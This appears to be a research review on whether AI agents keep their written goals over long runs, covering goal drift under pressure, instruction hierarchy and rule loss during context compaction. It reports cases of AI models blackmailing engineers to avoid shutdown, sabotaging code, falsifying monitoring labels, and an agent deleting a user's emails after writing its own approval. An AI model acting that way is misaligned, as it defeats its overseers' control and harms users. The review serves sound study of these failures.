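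Keeping a model more firmly in its Assistant character might not help it run a shop. Setting prices is closer to the practical requests that kept the models in character than to therapy conversations. If training had made Anthropic's shopkeeper too eager to help, as the company suspected, an agent like it could sell below cost while staying in its usual character.

A character that behaves well in conversation may also behave badly once it can use tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* attributes much of the problem to a gap in training. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was chat without tools. When Anthropic later ran a scaled-down version of its training, focused on alignment, on a smaller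 model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off.

Newer models also have this problem. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. It is also unclear how long improvements last. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports early gains from automated work on alignment training, but the company did not test whether they would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A company that trains an agent's character and then trains it heavily to make money could undo some of the character training.

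### Looking for a goal inside a model

An agent's direction depends on its goal as well as its character. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a goal in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. Their agent moved one square at a time towards a goal on a grid. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, so the agent did not need to explore or remember. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open rooms to mazes.

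The researchers first compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was evidently responding to the structure of the task rather than to the layout of a particular grid.

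They then added a key. The agent succeeded every time when it needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. In another setting they removed the door, so the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only 2.8% of the agent's moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

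Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't fully suppress that association. Supporters of training could cite the result as a case where a written goal failed to control a trained tendency. It is equally a warning about training, because the tendency was probably an unintended side effect.

The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that try to recover information from the model's activations, to label each square as agent, goal, wall or open space. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. The decoded maps were blurred, with several squares near the true position often labelled as the agent or the goal. The probe's best guess for either position was still less than two steps away on average on the largest grids, but walls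 were harder to recover.

The agent's moves broadly fitted these maps. On average, 82.5% were optimal for the decoded map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. Some of these matches could be luck, however, because the agent had only four possible moves and more than one was often correct.

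The maps the probes recovered were about 75% accurate before the model reasoned about a move and 60% afterwards. Another probe, trying to predict the agent's next move, was right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model seems to have put less emphasis on the map as it chose a move.

These findings are good evidence that the model represented a goal and used it, but they don't show that the goal was stored in the weights. The prompt supplied the goal's position, which differed from grid to grid, so the probes were detecting the effect of text on the model's activations. Training had given the model the ability to turn that text into a rough map and a sensible move. The experiment is also weak evidence about drift, because it removed the need for memory.

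The study also did not establish that the decoded information caused the moves. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. This affected the choice of move only when they changed every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. A monitor might therefore find the right goal in an agent's activations even if that information doesn't control the next action.

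### What training leaves to others

Training gives a model general dispositions, but each task has its own goal. Training might make a model careful with other people's money, for example, but a shop's owner still has to supply the shop's rules. This is one reason that an organisation's own rules may fare differently from trained safety norms after compaction, as a later section discusses.

A trained disposition also takes much more work to change than a line in a goal file. Maiya and colleagues needed 12,000 texts for each combination of model and character, in addition to the teacher's answers, and revised their constitutions after testing early versions. The goal could be even harder to change in integrated agents, where training supplies the control as well as the skills. This problem is discussed in the later section on who should hold the goal.

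An owner also cannot read a disposition as they would read a file. To find out which traits each model preferred, Maiya and colleagues had it choose between pairs of traits, then used another model to judge 25,000 of its answers. Even a test on that scale covers only the traits someone thought to include. Training on one narrow task can change behaviour that seems unrelated, as it did in the models that learned to write insecure code.

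Some observers think newer models have less coherent personas than older ones. Heavier reinforcement learning could cause this by moving a model further from the human text it first learned from. But this view is based on impressions, and Marks and colleagues have a different impression. They did not find that the persona theory had become worse at predicting behaviour, even though post-training expanded substantially during 2025, but they think it could in future. Measuring the same traits in successive models would be a better test than relying on either impression.

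Some commentators see the success of scaffolds as an argument for training. If a simple watchdog running on the same model as the agent stops it from repeating mistakes, the model must already be able to recognise those mistakes and only fails to check for them at the right time. Developers could record how the agent behaves with the watchdog and train the model to behave that way without it. The second stage of Maiya and colleagues' method is similar, except that the examples come from a different model. The small gains Claude Opus 4.6 made when a second copy of it supplied reminders also fit the argument.

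Training is therefore a plausible replacement for some scaffolding, but someone still has to identify each missing habit and teach it without damaging others. The argument applies only to skills, not to information such as today's wholesale price or permissions such as the price check.

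## Does a written goal keep its hold over a long run?

A written goal is useful on day 20 of a run only if it still affects what the agent does. Researchers have tested this by keeping a goal in the system prompt for an entire run and measuring whether the agent keeps pursuing it. An agent that drifts in these tests still has the goal in its prompt, whereas an agent whose scaffold summarises its history might lose the text.

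### Running a fund under pressure

In May 2025, Arike and colleagues published a test in which an agent manages a portfolio at a simulated hedge fund. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter it receives a new budget and growth forecasts, looks up emissions, and buys or sells stocks. All the fast-growing companies are heavy emitters, so no purchase can serve both goals.

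The pressure comes from messages the agent reads during the run. Some are news stories about rivals doing well with the opposite strategy. Others are complaints from investors and staff, such as one from a pension fund that retirees are losing benefits because of the fund's environmental principles. The agent also receives unrelated technical questions meant to distract it and, once it starts to drift, articles praising its new direction. None of the messages contains an instruction to change its goal.

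The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the baseline agent put 80% of its available budget into stocks that fitted the goal and the agent under pressure put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

All four models drifted over 30 quarters when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. But there was little drift when the prompt also called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, like the one from the pension fund, worked better than blunt demands.

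In a harder version, the agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Nobody told the agent when the fund reached the target, so it had to check. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed. Agents tended to drift more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even with the strong wording and no pressure.

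In this version, the researchers also scored inaction, as the share of the portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end minus the baseline's share. The models consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but it kept more of the old ones the longer the temporary phase had lasted. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its purchases in 240 runs. But Sonnet's inaction score was 0.72 in the hardest condition, with 64 temporary quarters followed by pressure. The abstract's claim of "nearly perfect goal adherence" in the hardest setting is therefore true only of Sonnet's purchases.

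Arike and colleagues suggest that agents may share a human tendency to treat actions and omissions differently. A simpler explanation is the design of the task, which prompts the agent to choose what to buy almost every quarter but leaves old holdings in place until the agent decides to reconsider them.

### Why the older models drifted

How far back the goal was in the text explained little of the drift on its own. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except in Haiku's inaction score.

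They then looked for pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever behaviour it finds in its context. They kept the incoming messages but replaced each of the agent's replies with a sentence of random characters. An agent that only copied the pattern would write more gibberish and never buy a stock. Drift scores rose with the number of gibberish replies and tended to be higher in models that had drifted more in the original test. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

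Swapping histories between models had effects in the expected direction. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run that Sonnet had started, and Sonnet began to buy some of the wrong stocks when it continued one that GPT-4o mini had started. Again, most of the individual differences were not significant.

The peer-reviewed version adds the strongest evidence. At the end of the temporary phase, Arike and colleagues erased the agent's history but kept its portfolio and system prompt. Drift no longer increased with the length of the phase. Since the goal and portfolio were unchanged, the history must have caused the increase, and the repeated-token test suggests that the history's content mattered more than its length. Pattern-matching is the most natural explanation, but erasing the history also removed the market news and everything else the agent had read.

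### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the fund test with newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. Their drift score describes the agent's investments at a given time:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

Suppose an agent has $1,000, with $800 in stocks that fit its goal and $200 in stocks that don't. The difference is $600, or 0.6 of the total, so the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. If it held the $200 as cash instead, the score would be 0.1. A score of 0 means that everything is in stocks that fit the goal, and 1 means that everything is in stocks that don't. Unlike Arike and colleagues' action score, which accumulates over the run, this score can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

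The models tested were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with and without extended reasoning. Each model did ten runs of each stock-trading experiment. Under 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift. So a clearly worded goal was enough to keep the newer models on course, as long as their own history contained no earlier drift.

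The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had managed the fund for 30 quarters and drifted away from profit. Each model received that history and continued for ten quarters with the profit goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning generally drifted even further. Gemini and Claude with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently recovered. Every model continued the same run, so a different starting run might have produced different results.

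A similar situation arises if the owner switches the shop to a better model on day 15. The new model gets the goal file, but if the scaffold passes on the full history, the model also sees two weeks of bad discounts, which it may imitate.

Menon and colleagues also used a temporary goal, this time to bring the fund's emissions below a target before maximising profit. The temporary phase lasted 16 or 32 quarters, and the researchers scored the next ten. They report five runs for the 16-quarter results. The newer models consistently recognised when the goal had changed, but some didn't fully follow the new one. In a takeover version, GPT-4o mini completed the temporary phase and ten more quarters before handing over to another model. Most of the models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks already in the fund.

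One Qwen3 transcript, from a run without a takeover, shows how this can happen. Qwen3 wrote that profit was now its only objective and called two weak stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although the system prompt included existing investments in the budget it had to use.

### Editing the goal and overruling it

Supporters of written goals point out that an owner can change an agent's aim by editing a line. Menon and colleagues tested this by having each model manage the fund for profit for 15 quarters, then changing the goal in the system prompt to low emissions for another ten without announcing the change. The pressure now favoured profit. They counted a model as adopting the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8.

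Qwen3 and Claude without reasoning consistently failed this test. In one run, Claude kept ranking stocks by growth and put its whole budget into two oil companies. With reasoning, Claude usually noticed the change, and once wrote, "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

Another experiment tested the instruction hierarchy, the principle that a system prompt should outrank a user's message. The system prompt set the profit goal, and a user message immediately after it told the agent to minimise emissions instead. The agent faced no other pressure. The researchers counted how many of ten runs, each ten quarters long, had an average drift below 0.2.

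The table covers the newer models. "Partly" means that a model did not recover consistently or showed notable drift.

| Model | Recovered after a takeover | Returned to the main goal after 32 quarters | Recovered after a takeover in the 32-quarter version | Adopted an edited goal | Obeyed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Always |
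| Qwen3-235B | No | Partly | Partly | No | Third best |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Partly | Partly | Partly | Usually | More often than without reasoning |

Only GPT-5.1 did well throughout. How well a model obeyed the system prompt was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. Qwen3 obeyed fairly well but did badly on most of the drift tests, while Gemini ignored the system prompt when it directly conflicted with the user but readily followed an edited system prompt. Menon and colleagues suspect that some models put the user first because they are trying to be helpful.

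Claude without reasoning overlooked an edited system prompt but followed a new user message. An owner who edits the goal file might therefore want to announce the change in a message too. The experiments didn't test doing both. An agent that readily follows new messages may also follow one from a customer.

Some apparent drift came from ambiguity in the goal's wording. The researchers repeated the first takeover without the sentence that told the agent to count existing investments as part of its budget. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently with that sentence but had trouble without it. The other models did slightly better or about the same with the sentence, except Gemini without reasoning, which did marginally worse. A clarifying sentence can evidently correct a misunderstanding, but this one didn't stop most models from following a bad history.

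### Other tasks, other weaknesses

The fund results only partly carried over to another setting. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room, with five runs per experiment. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure included hostile news coverage and reports of deaths. Drift was the share of insured-uninsured pairs that the agent put in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one wrong pair gives a score of 0.25.

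Most of the newer models kept to the goal over 45 steps of pressure, though less steadily than in the fund. The exceptions were Gemini without reasoning and Claude with reasoning. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3 still showed notable drift. The researchers also ran a temporary 30-step phase in which the sickest patients came first. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after that phase, all but Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning returned fully to the original goal.

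Bad histories were therefore less damaging here. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Patients also leave the queue, so old mistakes may disappear without the agent undoing them. An agent that drifts in this test may be giving priority to a patient who would otherwise die, so stability isn't the same as correctness.

A value learned in training can also strengthen the competing goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in an AGENTS.md file and 12 programming tasks in random order. The code comments contained arguments against the rule. They ran each condition ten times per model, using GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

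One rule required the agent to skip a repeated security check so that a payment service would run faster. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at the start, but under pressure from comments that favoured security, it was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, there was little drift. GPT-5 mini and Haiku also tended to abandon rules that conflicted with privacy, while Grok drifted away from privacy.

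GPT-5 mini was among the most resilient models in the fund, so resistance to drift evidently depends on the goal as well as the model. An owner may find it harder to maintain a rule against refunds than a rule against revealing customers' addresses. Some of the comments, however, looked like real orders. The most severe was a mandatory notice citing the company's legal department, and an agent that obeyed it could reasonably have believed the company had changed its policy.

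### Do reminders stop the drift?

These results leave open whether drift keeps growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. At each turn of a conversation, they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which had the original goal. They measured the gap, D, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

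Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

If b is negative, the gap tends to settle around D* = −a/b. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, for instance, D* is 20, so a larger gap tends to shrink and a smaller one tends to grow.

In one task, three models had to write three formal bullet points while a user made increasingly incompatible requests, such as adding personal anecdotes. In another, the models played customers with a goal in simulated shopping and airline conversations. In both, the gap fluctuated without growing indefinitely. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the level at which the gap was estimated to settle for Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.4 to 17.6. An AI judge also gave the models' replies better scores for staying on goal when they received these reminders. In some cases, though, drift resumed afterward.

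The evidence for a plateau is limited. The conversations had only about ten turns, far fewer than an agent would take in a month of running a shop. Random variation alone can also produce a negative b, because an unusually large gap tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. And GPT-4.1 may differ from a small model in style and ability as well as in how closely it keeps to the goal. Even if drift levels off, it might do so at an unacceptable level, such as an agent steadily selling one mug in five below cost.

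The finding about reminders is more useful, and it agrees with the modest gains Wu and colleagues got from a second agent that sent reminders. Unlike a goal in the system prompt, a late reminder puts the goal next to the decision. The fund experiments didn't include a late reminder, so they can't show whether one would have brought the agents that inherited a bad history back to their goal.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, badly

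An agent can also imitate mistakes unrelated to a competing goal. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

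H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Accuracy per step fell as the runs got longer. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, half of all runs would still be free of errors after 69 steps.

To find out why, the researchers wrote made-up histories with different shares of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models without extended reasoning became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but still lost accuracy after an error-filled history, so the damage depended on what was in the history, as it did in the fund.

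With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have taught the models to try to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent.

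Telling the models to recheck their work was less effective than showing them only their most recent turns. Rechecking helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed faster. Hiding older turns is easy when the next step needs only the latest total, but a shop agent might then forget a refund it had promised.

Adding numbers tests whether an agent can do a task more than whether it keeps to its goal. It is also far simpler than running a shop, where the agent can often notice and fix its mistakes. The researchers looked for the same pattern in records of failed agents on more realistic benchmarks, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it. These figures depend on how they interpreted each record.

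*Pigeonholing* (2026), a newer study, suggests that the problem extends beyond arithmetic. It shows models wrong answers earlier in a conversation, then measures their accuracy on reasoning problems. It reports that these answers can mislead even models that would otherwise be confident of the right one. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without the wrong answers did not predict its accuracy with them well. The prediction was better for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may be less easily misled, but this comparison doesn't show how they would behave over a long run.

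### Forgetting the goal or failing to act on it

The most likely explanation for these results is that the agent's record of its own behaviour weakens the influence of the written goal. The record has little effect at the start of a run, but each sale below cost gives the shop agent another example to follow. Repeating the rule might help, but removing or correcting the examples could help more. It would also be better to catch drift before the bad examples accumulate. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* trains a separate agent to detect and correct drift during the run.

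The right remedy depends on whether the agent has stopped taking the goal into account or still identifies what the goal requires but does something else. Asking the agent to state its goal gives some indication of which has happened. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of runs that included a temporary goal. Under pressure, GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal or a mixture of two goals in a large majority of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, even in the condition where it kept most of the stocks it was supposed to sell. Many of the newer models in Menon and colleagues' tests also named the right goal without fully acting on it.

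A statement isn't conclusive, because the question itself may make the model attend to the system prompt again. A better experiment would save a run just before a decision and continue it in several copies. For example, suppose the shop agent has been selling mugs below cost for a week and another customer offers $7. Researchers could leave one copy alone and make one change in each of the others. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

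| Change to the copy | The rule has stopped influencing the agent | The agent knows the rule but follows its past behaviour | The agent can't work out the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to state the rule | May get it wrong | States it correctly | States it correctly |
| Repeat the rule beside the offer | Refuses $7 | Often still accepts | Still accepts |
| Replace the bad sales in the history with good ones | May refuse | Refuses | Still accepts |
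| Erase the history but keep the rule and the cost records | Refuses | Refuses | Still accepts |

Each change needs its own copy because asking about the rule could also remind the agent of it. The researchers would have to run each version many times, since an agent might by chance accept the offer in some copies and refuse it in others. They should also save runs at several points during the month, because an agent that overlooks the rule in the first week may by the third week just be copying its earlier sales.

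## Does a written goal survive when the history is summarised?

In the fund tests, every model had its goal in the system prompt for the whole run. An owner's instructions aren't always in the system prompt. If the shop's owner sent the rule about cost as a message, and the scaffold replaces the agent's history with a one-page summary on day 19, the agent keeps the rule only if the summary includes it.

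### How compaction works

Scaffolds differ in the details, but compaction usually goes like this:

1. The scaffold counts the tokens in the context and compares the total with a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. The scaffold sends the history to a model and requests a summary. This is usually the same model that is doing the task.
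3. The scaffold discards the old messages and starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some scaffolds also keep the most recent messages.
4. When the new context fills up, the scaffold repeats the process. The model now works from its previous summary and whatever has happened since.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model has to write the summary before it sees the next request, so it can't know which details that request will make important. Later summaries can only lose more, because they start from what the earlier ones kept.

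A summary can easily leave out a standing rule. On day 19, it might report that the shop has sold 140 items, three orders are waiting to ship and a customer has just offered $7 for a blue mug. All of this is true, and the agent could work from it for days. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, explain that people and models naturally describe progress in positive terms, while rules often state what not to do, when to stop or whose approval to get. A summary can therefore seem complete without the rules. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down what they need to continue the task and leave out the rules because they need those only to continue it correctly.

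Anthropic's developer page *Compaction overview* suggests changing the instructions for the summary when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. This helps with losses the developer has noticed.

### The same request before and after a summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests what happens to rules during compaction. Each session begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the agent gets a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request includes everything the agent needs to carry it out, so an agent that refuses is probably following the rule rather than failing at the task. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, in this case an outside address.

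Seven models each attempted nine tasks three times under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. No model broke the rule when it was in the full history. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a second run, with five of the models and six attempts at each task, the rate of rule-breaking rose by an average of 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

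Chen then had a language model check whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 0% of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. In some of these episodes an attacker had interfered with the history, but a smaller check with three judges gave similar figures, 0% and 40%. An experiment on GLM-5.1 gives more direct evidence because it changed only whether the summary contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

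GLM may have scored perfectly after compaction because it follows rules well or because it summarises them well. To find out which, Chen had three models write summaries for one another. The table shows how often the agent then broke the rule, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
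| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in over half of its episodes when another model wrote the summary, while all three agents did well with GLM's summaries. Chen concludes that the failure comes from the summariser, not the agent. The summariser does seem to matter more, but the agent matters too, since Claude broke the rule only about a third as often as DeepSeek when both used DeepSeek's summaries. An owner who changes the model that writes the summaries could therefore make the shop agent less reliable without changing the agent.

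Shorter summaries kept the rule less often. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share that kept it fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### System messages and trained norms

Where an owner puts a goal may affect whether it survives compaction. Chen gave three models the same organisational rule through different channels. Compaction didn't increase violations when the rule was in the system message, but it increased them by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 points when it was a memory entry and 33 points when it came from a tool.

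This happened because the scaffold kept the system message intact and compacted everything else, as Codex does with its base instructions. The shop's owner would therefore do better to add the rule to the system prompt than to send it as a message. But some products don't let users edit the system prompt, and people often think of rules during a run, when a message is the natural way to send them.

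The other result compares rules an organisation made up with norms models already have from training. The table gives the increase in violations after compaction, averaged over the seven models.

| Forbidden action | Kind of rule | Increase in violations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing in a language other than English | Organisation's own | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | Organisation's own | 62 |
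| Sending a status report by email | Organisation's own | 43 |
| Buying something for more than $100 | Organisation's own | 43 |
| Running a database operation outside the approved region | Organisation's own | 33 |
| Deleting a table from a live database | Safety norm | 14 |
| Reading a private security key | Safety norm | 10 |
| Revealing a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Switching off security logs | Safety norm | 0 |

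The average increase was 50 points for the organisation's own rules and 6 points for the safety norms. Chen attributes the gap to training. A model that has lost the written ban on revealing social security numbers will usually still refuse to reveal one, but it hasn't learned in training that this company writes its emails in English. Chen chose safety norms that models often uphold without being told, so a smaller increase for those norms isn't surprising, but the size of the gap still matters to an owner. The shop's rule about cost is most like the spending limit, so training probably gives the agent little help in following it once the text is gone.

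This supports part of the case for training, since compaction doesn't touch the weights, but only for norms general enough to train in advance.

### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy is pinning, in which the scaffold copies the rules into a separate store, excludes that store from compaction and restores the rules word for word after each summary. It also checks that the new context still contains them. In the shop, the agent would read the summary of the past 19 days and then the owner's exact sentence about cost.

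Pinning brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. In a separate test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the limit, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in their full history. An agent also followed the relevant rule when the scaffold pinned 15 others beside it.

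Chen reports several limits. Pinning only works for rules that the scaffold can quote, so it can't preserve an expectation that nobody has put into words. A model may also be unable to tell a real policy change from a message that merely claims to come from the operator, so Chen thinks the operator needs a separate, trusted channel for changes. The tests repeated each task only a few times, and language models judged whether the rules were still in the summaries.

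### Longer histories and other instructions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of instructions in much longer histories. They define a side constraint as a user's requirement or preference about how to do a task, which continues to apply later in the session. They distinguish five kinds, which the shop examples illustrate.

| Kind | What it governs | In the shop |
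|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | "Don't issue refunds until I approve them" |
| Information | What it may reveal or record | "Never give suppliers a customer's address" |
| Process | How it reaches a decision | "Look up the current cost before quoting a price" |
| Preference | Which of several acceptable options it picks | "Use the local wholesaler if the prices are equal" |
| Output | The form of its messages | "Keep replies to customers under 100 words" |

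Their opening experiment was based on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b was asked to review an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The scaffold summarised the history at 100,000 tokens and then prompted the agent to continue. The researchers ran five sessions from each of 20 summaries, for a total of 100. No agent deleted anything before the history was summarised, but agents deleted emails in 30 of the sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

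Repeating the lost instruction right after the summary considerably reduced the number of sessions with deletions, but 13 still had them. In one, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 side constraints, one at a time, into long records of chats, tool use and research. On average, only 17% remained after compaction. That average includes two methods that retained almost nothing, one that kept only the latest turns and one that deleted less informative words. The language models that wrote summaries retained about 23% on average, and GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 7% on chats to 98% on research with the same prompt.

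That prompt had a section for the user's constraints, but such a section didn't always help. On the chats, adding an explicit request to preserve every constraint raised retention from 1–3% to 25–38%. Summaries of shorter histories kept more constraints, with retention reaching about 90% for 10,000-token histories in the tool-use records. Constraints that appeared late in the history or were labelled important were also kept more often. In another set of 126 constraints that people had written in software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

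The researchers measured compliance by asking a model to choose between two responses, one of which followed the constraint. The percentages below show how often it chose that response. Each range covers the three kinds of record, and the figures in rows with a summary are averages over several compaction methods.

| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46–51% |
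| Full history with the constraint at the start | 59–71% |
| Summary of that history | About 54% |
| Summary with the constraint added after it | 94–98% |

Summarising the history removed most of the constraint's effect, which was modest even with the full history. Putting the constraint after the summary made its effect larger than it had been with the full history, probably because the constraint was now close to the decision and there was far less other text in the context.

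The researchers' remedy uses this. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any new side constraint to a list. After compaction, the scaffold places the list after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose to 93% to 96%. An agent with a summary and a good list of rules may therefore follow the rules better than an agent with the entire history.

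### Where the two studies disagree

Chen agrees with Wang and colleagues that compaction often drops rules and that a separate copy restores most of their effect. Their results differ on how reliably agents follow the rules they have. In Chen's main tests, agents never broke a rule that was in the full history or pinned, but Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes did in both situations.

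Length probably explains part of the difference. The uncompressed history in Chen's GLM experiment had 5,900 tokens, while most of those in *Lost in Context Compaction* had about 100,000. That study's summaries averaged several hundred tokens, about as long as Chen's 300-word limit allowed or longer, but covered far more material. The studies also measured compliance differently. Chen checked actual tool calls in sessions that always ended with a clear temptation, whereas most of the compliance figures from Wang and colleagues come from questions with two possible answers. When they let a model respond freely to six of the constraints, it complied 73% of the time with the full history, 32% after compaction and over 99% with the constraint added after the summary. The two-answer format is therefore unlikely to have caused the main result.

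Neither study shows how often rules disappear during ordinary work with the strongest models, but Salle and colleagues come closer. They gave agents several hours to rebuild a program from scratch, with three rules in the first message: no copying the original, no internet access and no building on the original's code. The summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist, yet summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. On average, the first summary of a run omitted about one rule and the tenth about two.

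They also examined 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent and found 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81% of them, far more than in the artificial tests. But many of these constraints described features to build, which the summaries lost only 6% of the time. The summaries lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. A user who checked only the finished product might not notice that these were missing.

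Losing a rule from the summary had less effect in this study than in Chen's. In the programming runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of the cases where the summary had kept it. Among constraints that became relevant again in the real sessions, the figures were 29% and 19%. Both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 programming runs, and in ten of them it did so before any compaction.
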